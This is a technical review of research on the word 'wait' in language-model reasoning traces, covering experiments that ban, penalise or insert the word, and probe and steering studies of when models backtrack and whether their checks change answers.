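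NoWait also bans "any", "another" and "other". In another trace, a model describing a video under this ban substituted the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros" in the middle of English sentences. A ban on words can therefore cause language mixing by itself.

Qian and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale. Accuracy sometimes recovered as they banned more tokens, and they noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead. Because the word could still appear despite the ban, it is harder to attribute the loss of accuracy to its absence.

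To measure substitution across many responses, Yahan Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each one contained any reflection. Almost all of the larger model's reflective answers to GSM8K remained reflective when the words were banned. In one example, the model wrote, "There must be a mistake in my understanding," reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350.

They also tried asking the model to use formal language and avoid the listed words. This did a poor job of suppressing the words, and on one benchmark "wait" became more common. But on GSM8K, many answers that had contained reflection no longer did, and accuracy fell to 87.7%, compared with 89.5% under the ban and 91.2% with neither the ban nor the instruction. Losing the checks thus seems to have hurt accuracy more than losing the words. This evidence is only suggestive, because the instruction changed the model's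 whole style and AI judges of reflection can be unreliable.

Reasoning traces became considerably shorter under NoWait, which would not have happened if models had only swapped one word for another. Some checks must have disappeared and others survived in new words. *ReflCtrl* (2025) avoids the rewording by weakening the internal signal behind reflection instead of banning words. On GSM8K, this cut reflective text by 75–85% and other reasoning by 34–44%.

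### Banning the words only when the model is confident

If some checks are useful and others aren't, banning only the useless ones should work better than banning them all. Huang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* by banning "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "hmm" only when the model's confidence in its answer appeared high.

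At each blank line in the trace, their method has the model state a final answer on the side, without affecting the main trace. It then calculates a certainty score from the entropy of the predictions behind that answer:

C = 1 − (average entropy per token / log|V|)

Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and reaches its maximum, log|V|, if all the tokens in the vocabulary V are equally likely. The certainty score sets the probability of applying the ban to each token:

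p = max(0, (C − 0.9) / 0.1)

The ban is off when C is 0.9 or lower, applies half the time at 0.95 and applies always at 1.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with fixed probabilities, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AMC 2023:

| When the ban applies | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 25% of the time | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 50% of the time | 80.0% | 3,266 |
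| Always | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| According to certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

Each accuracy figure covers 120 attempts, from three runs on 40 problems. The certainty-guided ban produced 14 more correct answers than the constant ban. It also produced 10 more than the ban that applied half the time, although the traces under those two bans were about equally long. The timing of the ban therefore seems to matter, not just the amount of text it removes. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain with so few problems.

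The constant ban lowered this model's score by almost 11 points here, but by only one point on the same exam under NoWait. Without the ban, the model scored 87.5% for Huang and colleagues but only 73.0% for Chenlong Wang and colleagues, who ran it without its usual chat formatting. With the ban, the scores were much closer, at 76.7% and 72.0%. The words may help only when the rest of the set-up lets the model work normally. If so, the NoWait results may understate how much they help.

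Selective removal is good evidence that the same word can be useful in one place and useless in another. This pattern would result if RL or distillation had strengthened "wait" for the checks that help and the habit had then spread to places where it does nothing. But the evidence is more about the place than the word, because once a model has the right answer, removing almost anything that follows should be harmless. Huang and colleagues also tested DEER, which ends the trace when the model is confident, and it scored the same 88.3% on this exam, with longer traces.

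Across seven models and four benchmarks, the certainty-guided ban shortened traces by 18.5% to 41.9%, and each model's average accuracy changed by at most three points. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B lost about five points on AIME 2024 under NoWait, but their accuracy on it did not drop under the certainty-guided ban.

Qwen3-32B did worst, mainly because it fell from 71.4% to 64.0% on GPQA Diamond. Two research groups have found that this model loses six or seven points on these questions without its reflection markers. In this experiment, the certainty score may partly explain the drop. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a model that is split between three of the four options still gets a score of about 0.91 for that choice, which is high enough to turn the ban on some of the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B and Qwen3-14B improved slightly on the same questions.

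Huang and colleagues counted how often the four banned words still appeared, but didn't check whether phrases such as "let me verify" replaced them. Since the traces became much shorter, rewording can't have preserved all the verification steps.

### Penalising the words during training

A ban forces a finished model to write in an unfamiliar way, whereas training gives it a chance to adapt. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, used RL to discourage 13 words and phrases, including "wait", "but", "check" and "hold on", in distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned

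reward = 1 − α₁ f(number of reflection words) − α₂ f(length)

The function f ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the average for the model's correct answers to that problem. The weights α₁ and α₂ always add up to 0.2, so even the wordiest correct answer earns at least 0.8. The share of the weight placed on reflection words increases when their number passes 40 and again when it passes 80.

On five mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model's average accuracy rose by 5.8 points while its responses became 53% shorter. The larger model gained 2.7 points with responses 35% shorter. These distilled models seem able to learn to do without most of their reflection markers, even though they do worse when the markers are suddenly banned.

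But the gains may not come from writing fewer of these words. Both models were also trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and there was no matching run without a penalty to show how much that training alone would have helped. The evaluation also cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens. The smaller model's responses to AIME problems averaged more than 12,000 tokens before training shortened them, so many of those earlier responses were probably cut off.

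Comparing the two penalties is more informative, because both versions had the practice. When only reflection words were penalized, the smaller model gained 5.6 points and its responses became 30% shorter. When only length was penalized, it gained 1.4 points and its responses became 58% shorter. Discouraging these words was therefore less harmful than discouraging length in general, although the length penalty also shortened the responses much more.

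A model can avoid a penalty on particular words by rephrasing. "Maybe" and "perhaps" are not on the list, although Zewei Yu and colleagues found one or both among the common reflection words of three other models. Rephrasing can't explain everything, because the word penalty alone also made responses much shorter. On one problem about infinite sums, the original 7-billion-parameter model used 115 reflection words in 9,713 tokens, while the retrained model reached the same answer with eight in 1,479 tokens.

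Those eight include "Wait, is that right? Let me check." The penalty on any single word is tiny. If the number of reflection words typically varies by about 20 between correct answers, removing one more word from an average answer raises the reward by only about 0.0006. The last few could therefore remain whether or not they help, so their presence doesn't show that training kept the useful checks.

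The result also depends on the RL method. Zewei Yu and colleagues used one that compares each reward with the average of the others for the same problem. When they switched to GRPO, responses became 65% shorter but accuracy fell by 2.7 points. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all the answers to a problem are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalties, and the division magnifies those small differences until brevity counts as much as correctness does on other problems.

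## What happens to accuracy when “wait” is added?

Adding "wait" to a reasoning trace can raise accuracy, mainly when the model has stopped after very little reasoning or has just made a mistake. Adding it many times, or after correct work, can lower accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from distilled models and ordinary chat models, so it is more useful for understanding how models respond to the word than why RL-trained models write it.

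Adding "wait" could improve accuracy for three reasons. The model writes more text before it answers, which gives it more computation. It may also react to the word's meaning, which suggests that something is wrong. Finally, the model gets another chance to answer, and it may solve a problem on the second try even without a hint.

### Budget forcing

The usual way to add "wait" is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*. To lengthen a trace, the software replaces the model's end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait" and lets the model continue. It can do this several times. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker early, followed by "Final Answer:".

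In one example, the model counts the letter "r" in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini. They didn't use RL on reasoning problems, and they left budget forcing on RL-trained models to future research. Their results show how a model reacts to "Wait" after being trained to copy another model's reasoning, so they can't show whether RL made the word useful.

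With budget forcing, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains levelled off at about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, extending each trace twice:

| When the model tried to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
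| It stopped | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| It continued with no added word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| It continued after "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| It continued after "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| It continued after "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

They concluded that "Wait" generally works best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem. On GPQA Diamond, all three words gave the same score, four questions higher than without extensions. On MATH-500, neither "Wait" nor "Hmm" made any difference.

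In the row without an added word, the model got 14 fewer problems right on MATH-500 and five fewer questions right on GPQA Diamond, so more computation alone did not improve accuracy. However, no word follows naturally at the point where the model would have stopped, and the awkward restart may have caused some of the loss. The traces may also have differed in length.

### Comparing the words again

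In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) ran a more reliable comparison on three distilled versions of R1, sampling many answers to each problem, including 64 for each AIME problem. They also tried the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again" and a new token that they trained to make the model continue thinking.

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Ringel and colleagues gave the new token a copy of the embedding of "Wait" and then used GRPO to adjust only that copy. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether it was in the requested format.

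These are the results for the two larger models, with up to three extensions. The standard errors are all below one percentage point.

| Model and benchmark | No extension | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Instruction | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 89.1% | 92.9% |
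| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 79.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 79.6% | 81.9% | 86.2% | 86.0% | 80.3% | 90.0% |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 36.9% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 35.7% | 41.3% |

"Wait" and "Hmm" worked about equally well, and both clearly beat "Alternatively" on the easier benchmarks. So the choice of word matters, but "Wait" isn't uniquely effective. The explicit instruction hardly helped, although it was a plainer request for a second look than any of the words.

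This is probably because the models respond to what usually follows a word in the traces they learned from. In those traces, "wait" and "hmm" often come before a check, but instructions to critique a step are probably rare. Even a word that doesn't suggest doubt can work this way. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that starting with "Okay" is enough to trigger reasoning behaviour.

The trained token usually did better than "Wait" wherever "Wait" helped. It has no dictionary meaning, but the model often rechecked its work after it. In one problem about a farmer's weekly income from eggs, the smallest model first got $7,938. After the token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the correct answer, $294. The token also made traces longer, so some or all of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

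The marking method can reverse the apparent effect of "Wait". On GSM8K, a program that accepted only answers in the requested format scored the smallest model at 66.0% without extensions and 62.9% with "Wait". When Ringel and colleagues had a language model judge the answers that the program could not read, the scores rose to 78.1% and 80.1%, so "Wait" had slightly improved the answers but worsened their formatting. For the trained token, the same change in marking cut the gain from 14.8 points to 5.6.

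The Qwen models gained almost nothing on AIME. The smallest model's traces averaged about 8,000 tokens on that exam, and the limit was 8,192, so it must often have reached the limit before trying to stop. In those cases, the software could not add "Wait". The 7-billion-parameter model lost eight points on the same exam when NoWait banned its reflection markers, but gained only about one when Ringel and colleagues added "Wait". It may already have been checking its work enough.

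In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tested budget forcing in different model families, in models without reasoning training, and with other keywords. They also found that it helps in some cases but not others.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) went beyond three extensions, adding "Wait" to the same three distilled models until some traces averaged about 16,000 tokens. On GSM8K, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and solved 82.2% of the problems. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.7% before falling to 78.3%.

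Some simple accounting shows what these figures require. Let a be the share of answers that are already right. An extra round of reasoning corrects a fraction f of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of the right ones, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

At 82.2% accuracy, the extra round of reasoning helps only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 4.6 times the share of right answers it spoils. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points, so the added reasoning corrected at least 29% of the wrong answers, and more if it spoiled any right ones.

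If every round corrected the same share f of the wrong answers and spoiled the same share s of the right ones, accuracy would move steadily towards f / (f + s). Since it reversed direction, later rounds must have corrected a smaller share of the wrong answers or spoiled a larger share of the right ones. Both are plausible, because the easiest mistakes are corrected first and long traces can end in loops.

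Ghosal and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, and that the early gain is an illusion produced by this variety. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with spread σ, the reward forms another with spread σᵣ, and the distance between the centres is d. The expected reward is

1 / √(2π(σᵣ² + σ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σᵣ² + σ²)))

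If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, more variety at first brings some answers closer. The expected reward rises until σᵣ² + σ² equals d², then falls because too many answers are far from the best one. If the typical answer is already close, more variety only lowers the expected reward.

This explains the decline better than the rise. Mathematics answers are marked either right or wrong. When 82% of them are right, changes made regardless of correctness would spoil far more answers than they corrected. Variety alone can therefore hardly produce a gain of five points, so the extra reasoning must have favoured right answers.

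Ghosal and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's answers after each added "Wait". On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, and then to 3.0 as accuracy fell. An entropy of 3.0 corresponds to at least eight equally likely answers, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 78.3%, so the measure probably also counts different wordings of the same answer as separate answers. The rise still indicates that the model's output became much less stable.

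Accuracy may decline partly because the added text accumulates. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also makes a model continue, but keeps only one of the added stretches of reasoning in the model's working memory. Metel and colleagues report that accuracy then stays stable over a wide range of extensions. This is what we would expect if the accumulated text causes the decline.

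To test whether the computation itself was useful, Ghosal and colleagues used the same number of tokens to have the model solve each problem several times from the start, then took the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, the smallest model scored 10.1 points above its normal accuracy with this method and 11.8 points below it with repeated "Wait". Both methods used about the same amount of computation, so that can't explain the difference. Starting over gave the model several independent chances to answer, and the vote discarded occasional mistakes.

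Continuing from earlier work can work better than starting again. *The Sequential Edge* compared the two approaches with equal compute, using five open models and three benchmarks. Chains that refined earlier attempts beat independent attempts in 95.6% of the configurations. This method differs from that of Ghosal and colleagues, who stopped a model from finishing and pushed its reasoning far beyond its usual length.

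### Adding "wait" after a planted mistake

"Wait" has its largest effects when it comes directly after an error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. A model that readily corrects the user may leave the same mistake uncorrected in its own answer. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

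blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

Language models often fail to correct their own mistakes even when they can correct the same mistakes in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that did not reason before answering, and adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%. On grade-school problems, the models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 18.3% of the time when it was their own. Adding "Wait" raised their accuracy after their own mistakes to 79.6%.

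The word also closed much of the accuracy gap between chat models and reasoning models. Averaged over three sets of problems, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off improved from 11.7% to 86.8% when "Wait" was added, compared with 84.3% with the mode on. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to R1's 90.8%. These models could already correct the planted mistakes but usually didn't attempt to.

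Tsui traces this to training data. The typical example contains no correction markers in several ordinary fine-tuning datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets of reasoning traces. After Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model had evidently learned a general habit of checking.

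Other words worked too, but less well. On the grade-school problems, accuracy was 61.1% after "But" and 60.2% after "However", about 19 points lower than after "Wait". On the very simple questions, the gap was at most six points. All three words suggest that something is wrong, so the comparison can't show how well a neutral word would work.

Tsui also raised the length limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on the hardest problems, and accuracy without "Wait" barely changed, so the original limit wasn't preventing the corrections. This doesn't rule out a benefit from more computation, because a model that stops early doesn't use the extra room.

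These results probably overstate how much "Wait" would help in ordinary use. Every added "Wait" followed a mistake, so the experiment didn't measure how often the word leads a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Planted mistakes are also easier to fix than natural ones. When Tsui showed three small models their own mistakes as though a user had written them, the models corrected only about 4% to 11%.

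### Separating doubt from a second chance

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) used models' natural mistakes and also measured the harm after correct steps. Four chat models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they rated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far as percentages. Claude Opus 5.5 then found the first wrong step in each failed solution.

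Theron cut the solutions off at that step, changed both percentages to either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times. In another version, the model's own percentages stayed in place and Theron added a sentence beginning "Wait", which said that the step contained an error. The table shows how often the models went on to reach the right answer:

| Model | Own percentages | 95% | 10% | "Wait" sentence |
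|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

The first column shows the effect of another chance to answer on its own, because nothing in the text changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, a new attempt from the same point succeeded 21.4% of the time, so more than half of the successes after the "Wait" sentence might have occurred without it. For Phi-4, a new attempt almost never succeeded, but the figures for that model come from only 25 solutions.

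Comparing the 95% and 10% insertions isolates the effect of meaning, because they have the same format and almost the same characters, and differ only in the stated confidence. All four models corrected more mistakes after the 10% insertion, and each of the four differences is unlikely to be due to chance. The "Wait" sentence led to even more corrections, but it also explicitly pointed out the error and its location.

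Doubt inserted after correct steps led the models to abandon correct reasoning. When Theron inserted 10% instead of 95% there, the share of solutions that ended correctly fell from 92.6% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 81.8% to 68.8% for Llama, from 69.7% to 62.1% for Mistral and from 93.8% to 75.7% for Phi-4.

Whether inserted doubt pays off therefore depends on how often it follows a real error. If it gains G points after an error and loses L points after a correct step, the share of insertions that must follow errors is

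L / (G + L)

This break-even share is about 36% for Qwen2.5-7B and 67% for Mistral. Randomly placed "waits" in a mostly correct solution would fall far short of both. However, the calculation applies to a 10% tag, and a bare "wait" may be less disruptive because it doesn't mark the step as probably wrong.

In Theron's counts, a small change in the text led Phi-4 to write more backtracking words but not to correct more mistakes. After a 95% tag, it wrote words such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate" in 20.5% of its continuations, compared with 0.5% after its own percentages, which were nearly always close to 100%. Only 2.0% of continuations ended correctly after the tag, compared with 3.0% without it.

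### Inserted words and the model's own

"Wait" can help when a researcher inserts it even if it does nothing when the model writes it, because the researcher chooses where it goes. Tsui put "Wait" after known mistakes, and budget forcing adds it only when the model is about to stop. A model's own "waits" mostly come in the middle of a trace, after steps that may be right or wrong.

Low confidence helped when Theron inserted it at the right step, but the models hardly ever expressed it there themselves. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of errors for Llama and at most 1.6% for the other models.

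Reasoning models may be better at placing "Wait" themselves. When Tsui planted mistakes in the RL-trained model QwQ-32B's solutions to grade-school problems, the model began its continuation with "Wait" 72.5% of the time. An inserted "Wait" is most useful after a mistake, but without a matching count after correct steps, the figure can't show that QwQ-32B was responding to the mistakes.

Corrections don't always begin with "wait". With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the planted mistakes on average, and its most common first word on the grade-school problems was "The".

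## Does “wait” mark a real change of mind?

"Wait" tends to appear when a model is unsure of its answer, so it usually isn't a meaningless tic. But the check that follows rarely changes the answer, mainly because the model has often already reached the right one. The word is most likely to matter before the model has settled on an answer.

### Reading the answer early

As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict something about the model, such as its final answer. Researchers train the probe on traces whose final answers they know and then apply it partway through new ones. If the probe can predict the final answer from the activations three sentences into a trace, those activations already contained that information.

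Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and from the harder GPQA Diamond. A probe that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance, so they used one that combines all the tokens so far:

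score of answer c = Σₜ wₜ (v_c · hₜ)

Here hₜ stands for the activations at token t, and v_c is a pattern the probe has learned to associate with answer c. The weights wₜ sum to 1 and are larger for tokens the probe treats as more informative.

A probe might pick up information that the model itself doesn't use. Boppana and colleagues therefore also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. As a third measure, they had another language model read the partial trace and name an answer only if the text already presented one as settled.

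On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the model's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace, long before it could be read from the text. In one trace, where R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe gave the final answer more than 90% confidence from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On GPQA Diamond, predictions from the probe, the forced answers and the text all started near chance and improved gradually, so the models seem to have needed much more of their reasoning there.

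Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 80% and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the text in those traces therefore contributed little to the answer.

Boppana and colleagues then asked whether R1 also backtracks when it is already sure. A language model labelled each step that contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a return to an earlier point. In 215 of 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below that level. These traces contained fewer than half as many such steps:

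| Per 100 steps | Confident throughout | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realisations | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracks | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

According to the abstract of *Reasoning Theater*, these turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The counts support a weaker claim. If both groups of traces were equally long, almost a quarter of the turning points would come from traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. That share would be lower if these traces were shorter. The other group also includes traces in which confidence dipped only slightly below 90%.

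The timing is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20% in the probability of the leading answer and checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a change as at other times. They were not on GPQA Diamond, and with GPT-OSS the turning points tended to come before the change. The results also varied considerably with the window size and the threshold.

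Some traces do show a clear change of mind. In one, R1 was asked what a print statement without parentheses would output in Python 3. R1 first favoured the answer correct for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions. The text and the probe's prediction then both switched to "none of the above".

A probe can also predict backtracking itself. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* reports that 3–10% of the chunks in reasoning traces involve backtracking, and that these chunks tend to cluster. Probes on the model's activations predicted when backtracking would start better than features of the text did. At best, they caught 47% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the other chunks. The activations therefore contain some, but far from complete, information about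 a change of course before the model writes anything about it.

### "Wait" before and after the jump

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang and colleagues used forced answers to sort individual uses of "wait". They cut each trace at many points, prompted the model for an answer at each one, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability often jumped suddenly instead of rising smoothly. They located the jump at the point where the average probability over four steps differed most from the average over the next four.

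They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A rethink typically questions or extends the current line of reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually". A recall typically announces a check of an answer the model already has, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

Hwang and colleagues compared two models built from Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B learned from about 1,000 of R1's traces. In traces that reached the correct answer, s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as the R1 distillation. But a rethink in the R1 distillation was about four times as likely to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. The two models wrote similar numbers of recalls.

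A small set of examples seems enough to teach a model to write "wait", but not to teach it when rechecking its work will help. We would expect this if writing the word and rechecking when it helps are partly separate skills.

The jump is the steepest rise in the trace, so any text shortly before it will be followed by a large rise, whether or not the text helped. Comparing two models reduces this problem because the same rule applies to both. A better comparison would include paragraphs that are equally close to the jump but begin with other words. Hwang and colleagues call their results correlational and say that targeted interventions would be needed to establish the role of individual "waits".

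"Wait" is also more common in traces that fail. At the start of a paragraph, the R1 distillation gave the word an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended incorrectly and 15.4% in those that ended correctly. Hard problems probably cause both the errors and the "waits", so this doesn't mean that the word causes the errors, but it fits the idea that the word appears when the reasoning runs into trouble.

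### What makes a model backtrack

To test what causes a "wait", researchers change the model's activations directly, because correlations with confidence can't establish the cause. They often add a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the activations while the model writes. If the direction represents a cause of backtracking, adding it should produce more backtracking.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for such a direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and in its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran both models on the same traces and calculated

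direction = average activations shortly before backtracking − average activations overall

The direction worked best when it was computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Whatever the direction represents is therefore present before the model writes "wait".

When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither this direction nor the distilled model's own direction had that effect on the base model. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Fine-tuning thus seems to have connected an existing internal signal to a new behaviour.

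When Ward and colleagues converted the base model's direction into scores for individual words, it did not significantly raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so it doesn't simply make "wait" more likely. It probably represents something more abstract, possibly doubt, that triggers backtracking in the fine-tuned model. They didn't identify what it represents.

This direction is also only part of the cause. It was present in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it or failed to backtrack when it was there. Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals work together. They measured how often two words appeared, so they didn't test whether the extra backtracking improved any answers. They also studied just one distilled model, and RL might form the connection differently.

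*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) reports related results for the same pair of models. Changing internal features that help predict an upcoming "wait" changed how the model reasoned. The word is therefore one visible part of a wider change in the model's state.

*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) describes the opposite intervention in RL-trained models, removing the internal signal behind backtracking. This roughly halved the rate of backtracking, but accuracy did not change in several model families, on either mathematical or other reasoning problems. As in Ward and colleagues' experiment, the signal was present before the model wrote the interrupting word.

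In one model, the researchers traced this mechanism in more detail. They found a sensor, an evaluator of whether the reasoning is on track, and a component that produces the interrupting word. The base model already had all three, and RL added a gate that combines the sensor and the evaluator. So the backtracking seems to respond to real information about the quality of the reasoning, even though removing much of the backtracking did no measurable harm.

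*Reflection Steering* (2026) tests more precisely whether accuracy stays the same. Its method also removes an internal direction associated with reflection. On MATH-500, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 21.8% fewer reasoning tokens and lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A statistical test indicated that any difference in accuracy was smaller than one point. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which can happen because an experiment is too small. But MATH-500 is easy for this model, and the model still produced most of its usual reasoning.

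### Doubt can be real without being useful

The evidence so far concerns two different claims. "Wait" tracks doubt if the model writes it more often when it is unsure:

P("wait" | unsure) > P("wait" | sure)

It helps to resolve doubt if, from the same point in the same trace, the model is more likely to end up with the right answer when it writes the word than when something prevents it:

P(correct | "wait" written) > P(correct | "wait" prevented)

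"Wait" can be a reliable sign of doubt without improving the answer. A student may reread only the exam questions that seem hard, but misread them the same way each time. A model's check can fail similarly if it repeats the reasoning that produced the mistake. The check can also make no difference because the answer was already right, or because the model would have corrected itself without announcing it.

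Some models can usefully change their minds without writing a word like "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied an unusual kind of model that reasons through a series of internal states instead of text. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another for at least three steps and kept it. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option whose wording most resembled the question, so the model seems to have been rejecting superficial matches.

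Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 writes "wait" more often after planted errors. This is also evidence that the word tracks something real, but not that it fixes anything. The backtracking that disappeared in *Backtracking is Decorative* looks like a symptom in this sense.

The other half of the backtracking remained and may include the useful part. If a model backtracks for several reasons, as Ward and colleagues suspect, removing one signal could eliminate unnecessary backtracking and leave the kind that responds to a definite contradiction. The experiment shows that the models could do without about half of their backtracking, a narrower claim than the title makes.

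### How often a check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what happens after a model first reaches an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, four trained with RL and four distilled, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every line that stated a possible final answer, treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection, and checked whether the answer had changed.

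More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up between a sixth and almost half of the tokens, but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These averages conceal large differences between the tests. The table gives accuracy at the first answer and at the end of the trace for four of the models:

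| Model | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6% → 90.0% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 95.2% → 98.4% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 83.8% → 84.2% | 68.9% → 77.5% | 94.0% → 97.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% → 82.1% | 72.7% → 80.3% | 92.2% → 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% → 52.1% | 59.0% → 64.3% | 85.2% → 90.8% |

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 7.8% of the time and its final answer only 2.6% of the time. Its checks removed two thirds of the errors, even though very few of them changed anything. But on AIME 2024, they removed almost none of the errors. Perhaps checks catch slips on easier problems but can't help when the model lacks an idea it needs.

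The format of the answers could also explain the gain. AIME answers are whole numbers, but answers on the other two tests can be complicated expressions. If a model's first answer was mathematically right but in an unfinished form, it could be marked wrong, and restating it properly would then look like a correction. People checked 426 of the marked answers and judged about 6% to be wrongly located or in the wrong form, which is enough to account for a good part of a five-point gain.

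Kang and colleagues also tested the value of the later text by removing it. They trained a small model to recognise when Qwen3-8B had reached an answer, and stopped the reasoning there. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and token use fell by 29.9%, so the later checks do seem to add some accuracy. On AIME 2024, however, accuracy fell by 4.2 points even though the checks had added only 0.4, so the detector probably sometimes stopped the model before it had a real answer.

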